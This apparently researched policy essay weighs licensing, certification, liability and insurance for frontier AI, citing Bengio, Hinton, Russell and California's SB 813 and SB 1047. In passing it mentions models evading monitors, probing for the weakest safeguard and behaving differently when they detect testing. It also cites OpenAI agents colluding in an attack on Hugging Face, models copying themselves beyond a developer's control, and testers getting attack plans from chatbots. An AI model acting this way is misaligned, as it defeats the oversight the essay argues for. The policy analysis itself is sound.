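An aircraft manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single plane. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then lists the ways each system could fail, grades the failures by severity, and shows through calculations and tests that the worst ones are rare enough. The FAA also approves the factory and certifies each aircraft, and it can later order repairs or ground the fleet. Certifying an entirely new type takes roughly five to nine years.

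For large airliners, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, is one in a billion flight hours. Hazardous failures have a limit of one in 10 million, and major ones one in 100,000. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Regulators got the one-in-a-billion figure by working backwards from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk between them:

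$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can directly test whether a system fails only once in that time. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and combine the results. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is invalid if one event can disable both systems.

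This method is a poor fit for both AI and ordinary software. Parts wear out at measurable rates, but a bug produces the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Aviation regulators therefore don't ask for a failure rate for code. They require developers of the most critical programs to trace the code to written requirements and test every decision in it. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters rather than written instructions. Redundancy would also help less with AI. A company can use one AI system to monitor another, but two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same problems, and OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other in the Hugging Face attack.

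Grading failures by severity and withdrawing faulty products are easier to apply to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than an airline can ground its planes.

Aviation also shows what can go wrong when the developer supplies the evidence. The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and the company's safety assessment underestimated the danger. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, since most of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that built it.

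### Reactors

An American reactor traditionally needs a permit to build it and then a licence to run it. A company can also apply for both together, or have a standard design certified and use it at several sites. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the design and the site, a committee of outside experts advises them, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. Inspectors then monitor construction and operation. The first licence lasts up to 40 years. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing a certification application of about 12,000 pages, and the NRC took about six years to certify the design.

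Applicants for new designs must also estimate how likely a serious accident is, using a method known as probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each event they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core was damaged, and how likely that is. They then add up the results:

$$\text{core damage frequency} = \sum_i f_i \times p_i$$

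where $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year and $p_i$ is the chance that the safety systems don't stop it. Suppose a site loses outside power once every 20 years, and the backup systems fail to protect the core one time in 10,000. That sequence contributes $0.05 \times 0.0001$, or one damaged core every 200,000 years. The NRC's benchmark for all sequences together is less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and less than one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Behind these benchmarks is a goal from 1986, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby.

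These estimates supplement rather than replace older engineering rules, such as the requirement for several physical barriers, partly because analysts can't foresee every failure. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors at once, and three cores melted.

The structure of the method would be useful for AI, because a developer could list the ways its model might escape control and estimate how well each safeguard would work. But nuclear engineers have decades of data on pipes and generators, and nobody has comparable data on how often a model tries to evade its monitors. A capable AI system could also look for the weakest safeguard, whereas a pipe is no more likely to break on a day when a safety system is out of order. Multiplying average failure rates would therefore understate the risk from AI.

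A reactor also stays where it was built, and the main American emergency planning zone for radiation exposure has a radius of about 10 miles. An AI model is a file that someone can copy to another continent. In a 2023 statement, Bengio said, "Governments know where uranium is." He wanted them also to know the location of the most advanced models and of the hardware needed to train them. Tracking a model is realistic while it sits in a large data centre, but close to impossible once a developer publishes the parameters.

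### A frontier model goes through approval

Suppose a company in a country that has adopted Bengio's scheme plans a model with 2 trillion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. Training would take about $10^{27}$ operations by the rule of thumb given earlier. The company would need one approval before full training and another before release.

The company first registers the training run, reporting how much computation it will use, where the chips are and who will have access to the finished parameters. The regulator can check most of this, because a data centre of this size is hard to hide and the company probably rents or buys its chips from one of a few suppliers. The regulator learns how large the project is, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

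To get permission for full training, the company trains smaller versions and extrapolates. This predicts fairly well how accurately the full model will guess the next token, but it works much less well for specific abilities, such as finding a flaw in the software that is supposed to contain the model, so a strict regulator would have to refuse permission. A more practical regulator might let training proceed in stages, with tests at each stage and a duty to stop if the model crosses a specified line. Failing to find a dangerous ability is less informative than finding one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the ability may appear later when someone gives the model better tools.

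The largest gap comes before release. Suppose the company runs 30,000 simulated tasks in which the model could disable its monitoring, and the model never tries. By the formula used for drug trials, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as one in 10,000. If customers then give the model 100 million similar tasks a day, it could make 10,000 attempts every day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without an attempt.

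Even 3 billion trials would be convincing only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), an interview with the news site Transformer, Bengio listed early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness among abilities that were only theoretical a year before. A model with situational awareness can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a molecule acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use.

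Human testers also have blind spots. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. More recently, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, a US watchdog, pretended to be planning attacks while testing four leading chatbots already on the market, including ChatGPT and Claude. They got usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid, each in less than half a day, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

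The regulator's decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the company must demonstrate safety, it will probably fail. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and a company that says this would struggle to pass Bengio's test. Political pressure would probably push the regulator towards approval with conditions, such as a small group of users and no access to critical systems. That would be closer to a Phase I drug trial than to a full licence to sell.

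After release, the company reports incidents and the regulator watches for patterns. Developers update their models often, so the law has to specify which changes need new approval. If every change does, the regulator will get more applications than it can handle, but if only new training runs do, the law will miss improvements from better tools. Staffing would also be a problem. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies, and nothing on that scale exists for AI.

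### The case against licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. A few weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a rebuttal, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

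Kapoor and Narayanan argue that malicious developers would train models without a licence, and that catching them would take more and more surveillance as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million in seven years, which thousands of companies could afford. They conclude that licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

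They are probably right about any fixed level of ability. But training the newest models still takes enormous data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies providing the computing power could detect these training runs. A licensing system could therefore cover the most advanced models at any given time, while older abilities spread beyond its reach. Someone with Bengio's views might also value a delay of a few years highly, if researchers used it to develop better safety methods and defences.

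Kapoor and Narayanan's other main objection is that licences would concentrate power. If thousands of apps run on one model, they all share its security flaws, and every employer using it may reject the same job applicants. The few licensed companies would also have a large say in what counts as acceptable speech. They could capture the regulator too, partly by dismissing their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology, and Altman's enthusiasm for licences made that suspicion easy to believe.

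The two objections partly conflict, because a rule that nobody can enforce won't keep many competitors out. Both could still be true if licensing stopped law-abiding start-ups and academics but not criminals. A high compute threshold would reduce this problem, since most start-ups build on existing models and would never need a licence, but it would do little for a company that wanted to compete directly with the leaders.

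Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having only a few large firms, because a regulator can keep track of those. If so, the concentrated market that Kapoor and Narayanan fear would also help licensing work. Bengio's December 2023 statement partly addresses concentration by proposing several publicly funded non-profit labs in different democracies, so that no single company or government controls the most capable AI. Each lab would need a budget comparable to a leading company's.

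Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI is ready for an FDA, but they don't rule it out. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also note that the FDA's powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, after a toxic medicine had killed about 100 people, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. The science of clinical trials developed alongside the rules. An AI regulator could start with reporting duties and learn in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster. People who want approval now and people who want to build up to it probably disagree mainly about how much weight to give that possibility.

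In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build up to requiring approval. They recommend investing now in testing capacity, information-gathering powers and whistleblower protection, while avoiding heavy rules until the need is clear. These measures would cost companies little, and a regulator would need most of them anyway. They leave open who decides when the need is clear, and Bengio would say it already is.

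Lawyers have raised narrower problems. Daniel Ho (2024) and his co-authors complain that computer scientists propose rules that may be illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single AI super-regulator could clash with existing agencies, and favours incident reporting and outside audits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that free speech law may give models some protection but doesn't rule out licensing. But the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. This could matter a lot under Bengio's scheme, because a regulator might halt a training run after a company had already spent a billion dollars on it.

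### Certifying self-improvement

In the Economist in October 2026, Bengio and Lessig proposed a narrower use of the FDA model. They would bar autonomous recursive self-improvement above set thresholds until an FDA-like body certifies it. In such self-improvement, AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Two weeks earlier, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a similar bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

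Regulating one activity is simpler than regulating every powerful model, because the regulator doesn't have to define safety for everything customers might do. The activity is also close to what the scientists fear most, since people could lose the ability to check each new system before it builds the next. Some people in industry share the concern. Kornbluh quotes Meta's chief AI officer as saying it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement.

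It is hard to decide where ordinary research ends. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. If an AI system proposes an experiment, runs it and analyses the results, and a tired engineer approves each step, it isn't obvious whether the process is autonomous. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A limit on computation would be easy to check but would reveal little about human involvement. Limiting how much the AI may decide alone would address the danger more directly, but often only the company's employees would know about a breach.

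Certification would also face the hardest version of the evidence problem, because the most important systems would not yet exist when the company applied. Until researchers find a way around this, the requirement would probably work as a ban, and Bengio and Lessig may well be content with that.

Amodei would prefer to model AI regulation on the FAA. In his essay, he says Anthropic backed transparency laws while the risks were unclear, but the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risks unacceptable. The evaluators could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

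This goes well beyond what Amodei was sure of in 2023, but it may be weaker than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design complies. Amodei writes that regulators should block models that don't meet high safety standards, but his detailed list lets the government step in when it determines that a model is too dangerous. Under that wording, inconclusive tests would favour release. As in 2023, he would have models checked at release, so a company might be able to use an unapproved model to build its successor. Bengio and Lessig want to cover that case. Amodei accepts that tougher rules may become necessary if the most powerful systems start to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

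Private evaluators have support elsewhere. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, look for a path between self-regulation and strict pre-market approval. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, promotes independent verification organisations. Its author helped develop the idea and praises a bill by Obernolte and Trahan that builds on it, but concedes that the science needed for serious oversight is still a long way off. Private evaluators could probably hire experts faster than a government agency could. But if developers choose and pay them, the lenient ones will get more business, much as credit rating agencies competed for banks' business before 2008. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and charging the developers a fee.

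## Should developers pay for the harm their systems do?

A regulator that approves AI models has to judge their safety before they cause any harm, and the available tests are poor. Liability avoids much of this problem. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm if they fail, so it has a reason to be careful even when the state doesn't know which precautions work.

By autumn 2026, liability also appealed to people who wanted no new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argued that existing liability law would work better than regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Hinton, Bengio and Russell want both liability and regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does too, and he objected in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) that supporting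 liability is no argument against regulation.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most American injury claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A well-known test comes from a 1947 court decision about a runaway barge. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and $L$ is the loss. If a $2 million monitoring system would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, the developer should buy it, because the expected loss is $10 million.

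The victim has to identify the precaution the developer failed to take, which is hard when even the developer may not know why its model misbehaved. A developer that did what its competitors do would also have a good chance of winning the case, even if the whole industry's methods were inadequate.

Under strict liability, people must pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants similar treatment for frontier AI. The victim would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, but the developer would have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to hold back a model if none of them was good enough.

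### The joint position in Science

The three scientists set out a shared view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper with 22 co-authors, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. They posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published the final one in May 2024. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Developers would have to present safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

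The paper's proposal is closer to negligence than to Weil's position. Developers and owners would be liable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", including those that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the company can't predict. A company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knew what the model would do, since releasing it without knowing could itself be the fault. For a frontier model, this may be fairly close to strict liability, because the company could always have prevented the harm by not releasing the model.

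Bengio and colleagues would also make developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false. This is the best reason to have liability as well as regulation. A company knows its system better than any official does, and it would be less likely to exaggerate in a safety case if it had to pay for being wrong. The safety case would then give a court a record of what the company knew.

Eastland reports that few legal precedents settle who pays for the actions of a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be. Courts will soon have more guidance, since OpenAI faces a dozen suits over wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But those cases have identifiable victims and a defendant that can probably afford to pay them.

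### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected harm is

$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only

$$0.01 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

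If removing the risk would cost $5 billion, the fix would be worth 20 times that to society, but a company that considers only its own money will skip it. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because it changes the conditions under which the company has to pay but doesn't increase the money it has to pay with. The company also has no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster once it exceeds $100 billion.

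The largest developers are worth more than the company in this example. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic's valuation for its stock market listing is $1.5 trillion. A company worth that much would have an expected loss of $15 billion, still only 15% of the expected harm. Its shares would also collapse after such a disaster, so victims would probably collect far less than $1.5 trillion.

Extinction is an even bigger problem for liability, because no parties or courts would remain. The company's executives would also die, which gives them a reason for caution whether or not a liability law exists. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He and others have therefore looked for ways to make developers pay earlier.

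### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong, and a developer could lower its premium by making its systems safer. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Bengio and Lessig proposed insurance in their October 2026 Economist article, as Bengio had at the UN. Insurance fits Bengio's wish to put the burden on developers, who would have to convince an insurer with money at stake.

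But nobody could insure the company in the example. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total. Compulsory insurance could work well for a cyberattack that costs $5 billion, but most of the cover for a $10 trillion catastrophe would have to come from elsewhere.

Insurers are wary of covering even smaller losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack the data they need to set prices. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurance can do a regulator's job. A more hopeful reply, published by the Institute for Law & AI, points to start-ups that help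 insurers price AI risk, one of which employs the reply's author.

### A state backstop

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Today, the act requires each nuclear site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In a serious accident, the operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

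CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme of this kind for AI and introduce it in stages. The shared layer is probably the most useful part, because it gives each company a reason to worry about the others. A similar proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly pay for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't afford. Five companies like the one in the example could pay $500 billion, or 5% of the harm. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier companies that would enforce standards and review incidents.

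The cap is harder to defend. It helped persuade companies to build reactors, but it also limits what they pay for the worst accidents. Under a $16 billion cap, an AI developer would pay for at most 0.16% of the harm in the example, so the cap would mainly protect the developer.

The state could instead charge developers in advance. Trout (2024) proposes a risk-based fee for every training run above a compute threshold. In the example, with a one in 100 chance of catastrophe, a fair fee for the $9.9 trillion the company can't pay would be $99 billion, so the company would have to make the model safer or give it up. If the chance were one in 10,000, the fee would be only $990 million. Nobody can reliably tell those two risks apart today. The state would therefore again have to estimate the danger beforehand, which is much of the problem that liability was supposed to avoid.

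### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would let courts make a developer pay for a catastrophe that didn't happen. When a system causes a small harm that could have been a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In a simple version, the extra damages are

$$D = \frac{p \times H}{q}$$

where $p$ is the chance of the catastrophe, $H$ is its cost and $q$ is the chance of a near miss. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a 5% chance of a near miss. The damages come to $20 billion, which a $100 billion company can pay. Its expected cost is then $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, however, the formula gives $2 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again.

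American courts could not do this under current law. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A near miss that caused $50 million in damage would therefore support less than $500 million in punitive damages. A court would also have to estimate $p$. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it would have had to decide how close OpenAI's agents came to doing something much worse.

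Weil concedes in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. He proposes attaching the heaviest damages to the kinds of accident that developers can best prevent in ways that also reduce the catastrophic risk.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. The three scientists give regulation a larger role, and they have the stronger case. Liability can do a lot about harms that companies are able to pay for, but harms too large for them to pay for have to be prevented in advance.

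### The letter for SB 813

In April 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 18 others, including Lessig, urged California's lawmakers to pass SB 813, a bill that would have weakened liability. In a letter from Fathom (2025), the organisation that sponsored the bill, they called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and developers that chose to take part would have received "certain legal protections".

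The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes those protections as near-total immunity. If a system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the developer had a complete defence unless it had engaged in intentional misconduct. The defence also covered businesses that used the system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can't recover anything from the company or the developer.

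This is very hard to reconcile with the Science paper. A certificate amounts to a claim that the developer has taken proper precautions, and the scientists had wanted developers to pay when such claims proved false. SB 813 would have protected negligent developers in that situation. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

There is still a reasonable case for the letter. The governor had vetoed SB 1047 seven months earlier, and a voluntary scheme would at least have let outsiders examine some models. Certifiers would have had to look for "heightened care", which is more than negligence law demands, and plan for risks such as biological weapons and models escaping. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill for rewarding early action rather than relying on lawsuits.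 The signatories also acknowledged disagreeing about other policies.

A law can reward safety and still strengthen liability if it starts from a strict enough standard. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who signed the letter, proposes this approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Developers of the most powerful systems would face strict liability unless they could show that a system was safe enough not to count as abnormally dangerous. SB 813 also offered a reward, but it started from ordinary negligence and reduced that liability to almost nothing.

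The bill's author soon agreed to amend it so that a court would presume the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. The scientists could support the amended version without contradicting themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It stalled on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

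California's SB 813 came back in a different form, with a state commission to write standards for auditors and no liability shield, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Connecticut kept a milder legal reward in a pilot scheme, where certification helps a company in court without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. AI Frontiers favours compulsory insurance over certifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer has less reason to be lenient because it has to pay the claims.

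### Objections

Strict liability could discourage open research. A university that publishes a model earns little from it and can't control what people do with it, so even a small chance of a lawsuit might stop it from publishing. Bengio and colleagues answer that regulators should protect low-risk academic research and concentrate on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. This helps universities, but it doesn't solve the problem for large open-weight models, whose publishers would pay for the harm while outsiders got most of the benefit. Full liability could therefore stop some releases that would do more good than harm, though someone who fears loss of control over AI might accept that.

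Others object that a duty to buy insurance becomes a ban if nobody will sell it. A state backstop or better incident data could help. One could also accept the ban, since an AI system that no insurer will cover at a price its developer can afford may be too dangerous to release. Lack of coverage is only weak evidence of this at present, because insurers are also excluding fairly ordinary uses of AI.

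The hardest objection concerns users, because a developer may think it unfair to pay for what a criminal does with its model. Eastland quotes a researcher who calls the division of responsibility unsettled. But a criminal rarely has the money to compensate victims, and the developer can often add safeguards more cheaply than anyone else. Trout would therefore make developers alone liable for catastrophic risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers, but also to governments and standards bodies.

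The Science paper's standard seems better here than making developers solely liable. A developer would pay for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented, and users could still be liable for their own part. If only developers paid, the company in the self-driving example could again ignore the faults it had noticed.

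## Why did they back California's SB 1047?

In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported SB 1047, a California bill they saw as a modest first step while Congress was deadlocked. It would have required much less of AI developers than they had asked the US Senate to require. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, both houses had passed it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

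### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. In June 2024 a researcher at the think tank RAND told TIME that no existing system would qualify. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on extra data, had its own duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the computation.

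Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the plan, but could black out trade secrets and anything that threatened public safety. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". If the risk of such a harm was unreasonable, the developer could not go ahead.

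Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Another clause applied the same thresholds to harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. This would have covered many cases of loss of control. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

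The shutdown duty had a large gap. The developer had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of the model under its control, but not copies outside its control, which included published open-weight models and presumably a model that had copied itself to someone else's computer.

From 2026, the bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance. It would have given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and barred it from punishing employees who reported dangers. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

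The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to stop it. But the main penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computation used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computation could have paid up to $100 million for a first violation.

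### The August amendments

An earlier version of SB 1047 was tougher. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists in detail what Wiener changed after talks with companies and academics. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he presented the changes favourably.

Before the amendments, developers could have faced civil penalties for violations that harmed nobody. They would also have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which led some critics to claim that an honest mistake could send researchers to jail. A new Frontier Model Division would have received their safety plans. The amendments removed these provisions and gave the division's most important tasks to an existing state agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. They also required developers to specify tests before deployment rather than before training.

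The amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". Brookings judged that this probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries. Some changes strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish their plans and audit reports, and the state to write binding rules for auditors.

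Limiting the penalties probably weakened the bill the most. A company that skipped its safety tests would have owed no penalty if no harm followed. The attorney general could still have sought a court order, but the standard for one is high, and someone would first have had to find out about the skipped tests.

### The "bare minimum"

On 7 August, eight days before these amendments, the three scientists and Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They emphasised that it had no licensing regime and that developers needed no permission to train or deploy a model. They also emphasised that companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable even for a catastrophe.

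The comparison with the scientists' 2023 requests to the Senate bears them out.

| Request to the Senate in 2023 | Final SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Licences (Bengio and Russell) | None |
| Proof of safety before full training and again before deployment (Bengio) | The developer assesses the risk itself and needs nobody's approval |
| Removal from the market for crossing a red line, such as self-replication (Russell) | No red lines, but a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
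| An off-switch that the regulator can trigger (Bengio) | The developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls |
| Independent audits (Bengio) | Yearly from 2026 |
| Registration of powerful models or large training runs (Bengio and Russell) | No register, but compliance statements to the attorney general and identity checks on large cloud customers |
| A new agency with power to make rules (Bengio and Russell) | A board overseeing an existing agency, which updates the compute threshold and regulates audits |
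| Criminal penalties (Bengio) | Civil penalties only |

The bill more or less fully met only one request in the table, the one for audits. It also left the burden of proof with the state, though Bengio wanted to move it to developers. A developer could have released a model on its own judgement, and the attorney general would have had to show a court that the judgement was wrong.

The four professors stressed the bill's mildness because opponents said it would drive start-ups out of California. They replied that few start-ups could spend $100 million on training, and that the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. The bill also applied to every developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters to Texas wouldn't exempt a company. They thought it absurd that large companies would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety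 tests.

This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would cripple the industry, but it weakens the case that the bill would have prevented a catastrophe. The professors wrote that nobody could rely on the companies' voluntary promises because the companies had strong incentives to cut corners. The same incentives would have affected how the companies assessed their own models. Audits would have helped, as would the whistleblower protections, which the professors strongly endorsed. But an auditor would mainly have checked whether a company had complied with the law and its own plan, and a company could easily have complied with a weak plan.

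They also predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look like an even bigger mistake "within a year". That was too soon, since the incident that did most to change minds in California, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came almost two years after the letter.

### Support after the amendments

The scientists kept supporting the bill after Senator Scott Wiener weakened it. Bengio (2024), replying to Fei-Fei Li in Fortune that August, defended it as a measured first step. Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* includes a statement Hinton issued when the Assembly approved the bill by about three to one. Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He was still passionate about what AI could do for medicine, but he wanted "legislation with real teeth", and he thought California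 was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

Three weeks earlier, Hinton had signed a letter calling the bill remarkably light-touch. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill's duties were light but a company that caused serious harm by ignoring them could have paid much more than under the laws that followed.

On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, which Hinton also signed, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their view was useful evidence because some of them did that kind of work. The statement didn't represent the companies, since OpenAI opposed the bill and the signatories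 were a small fraction of the four companies' staff.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Several powerful Democrats opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Eight of California's members of Congress had told Newsom that the dangers were hypothetical, according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his message he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

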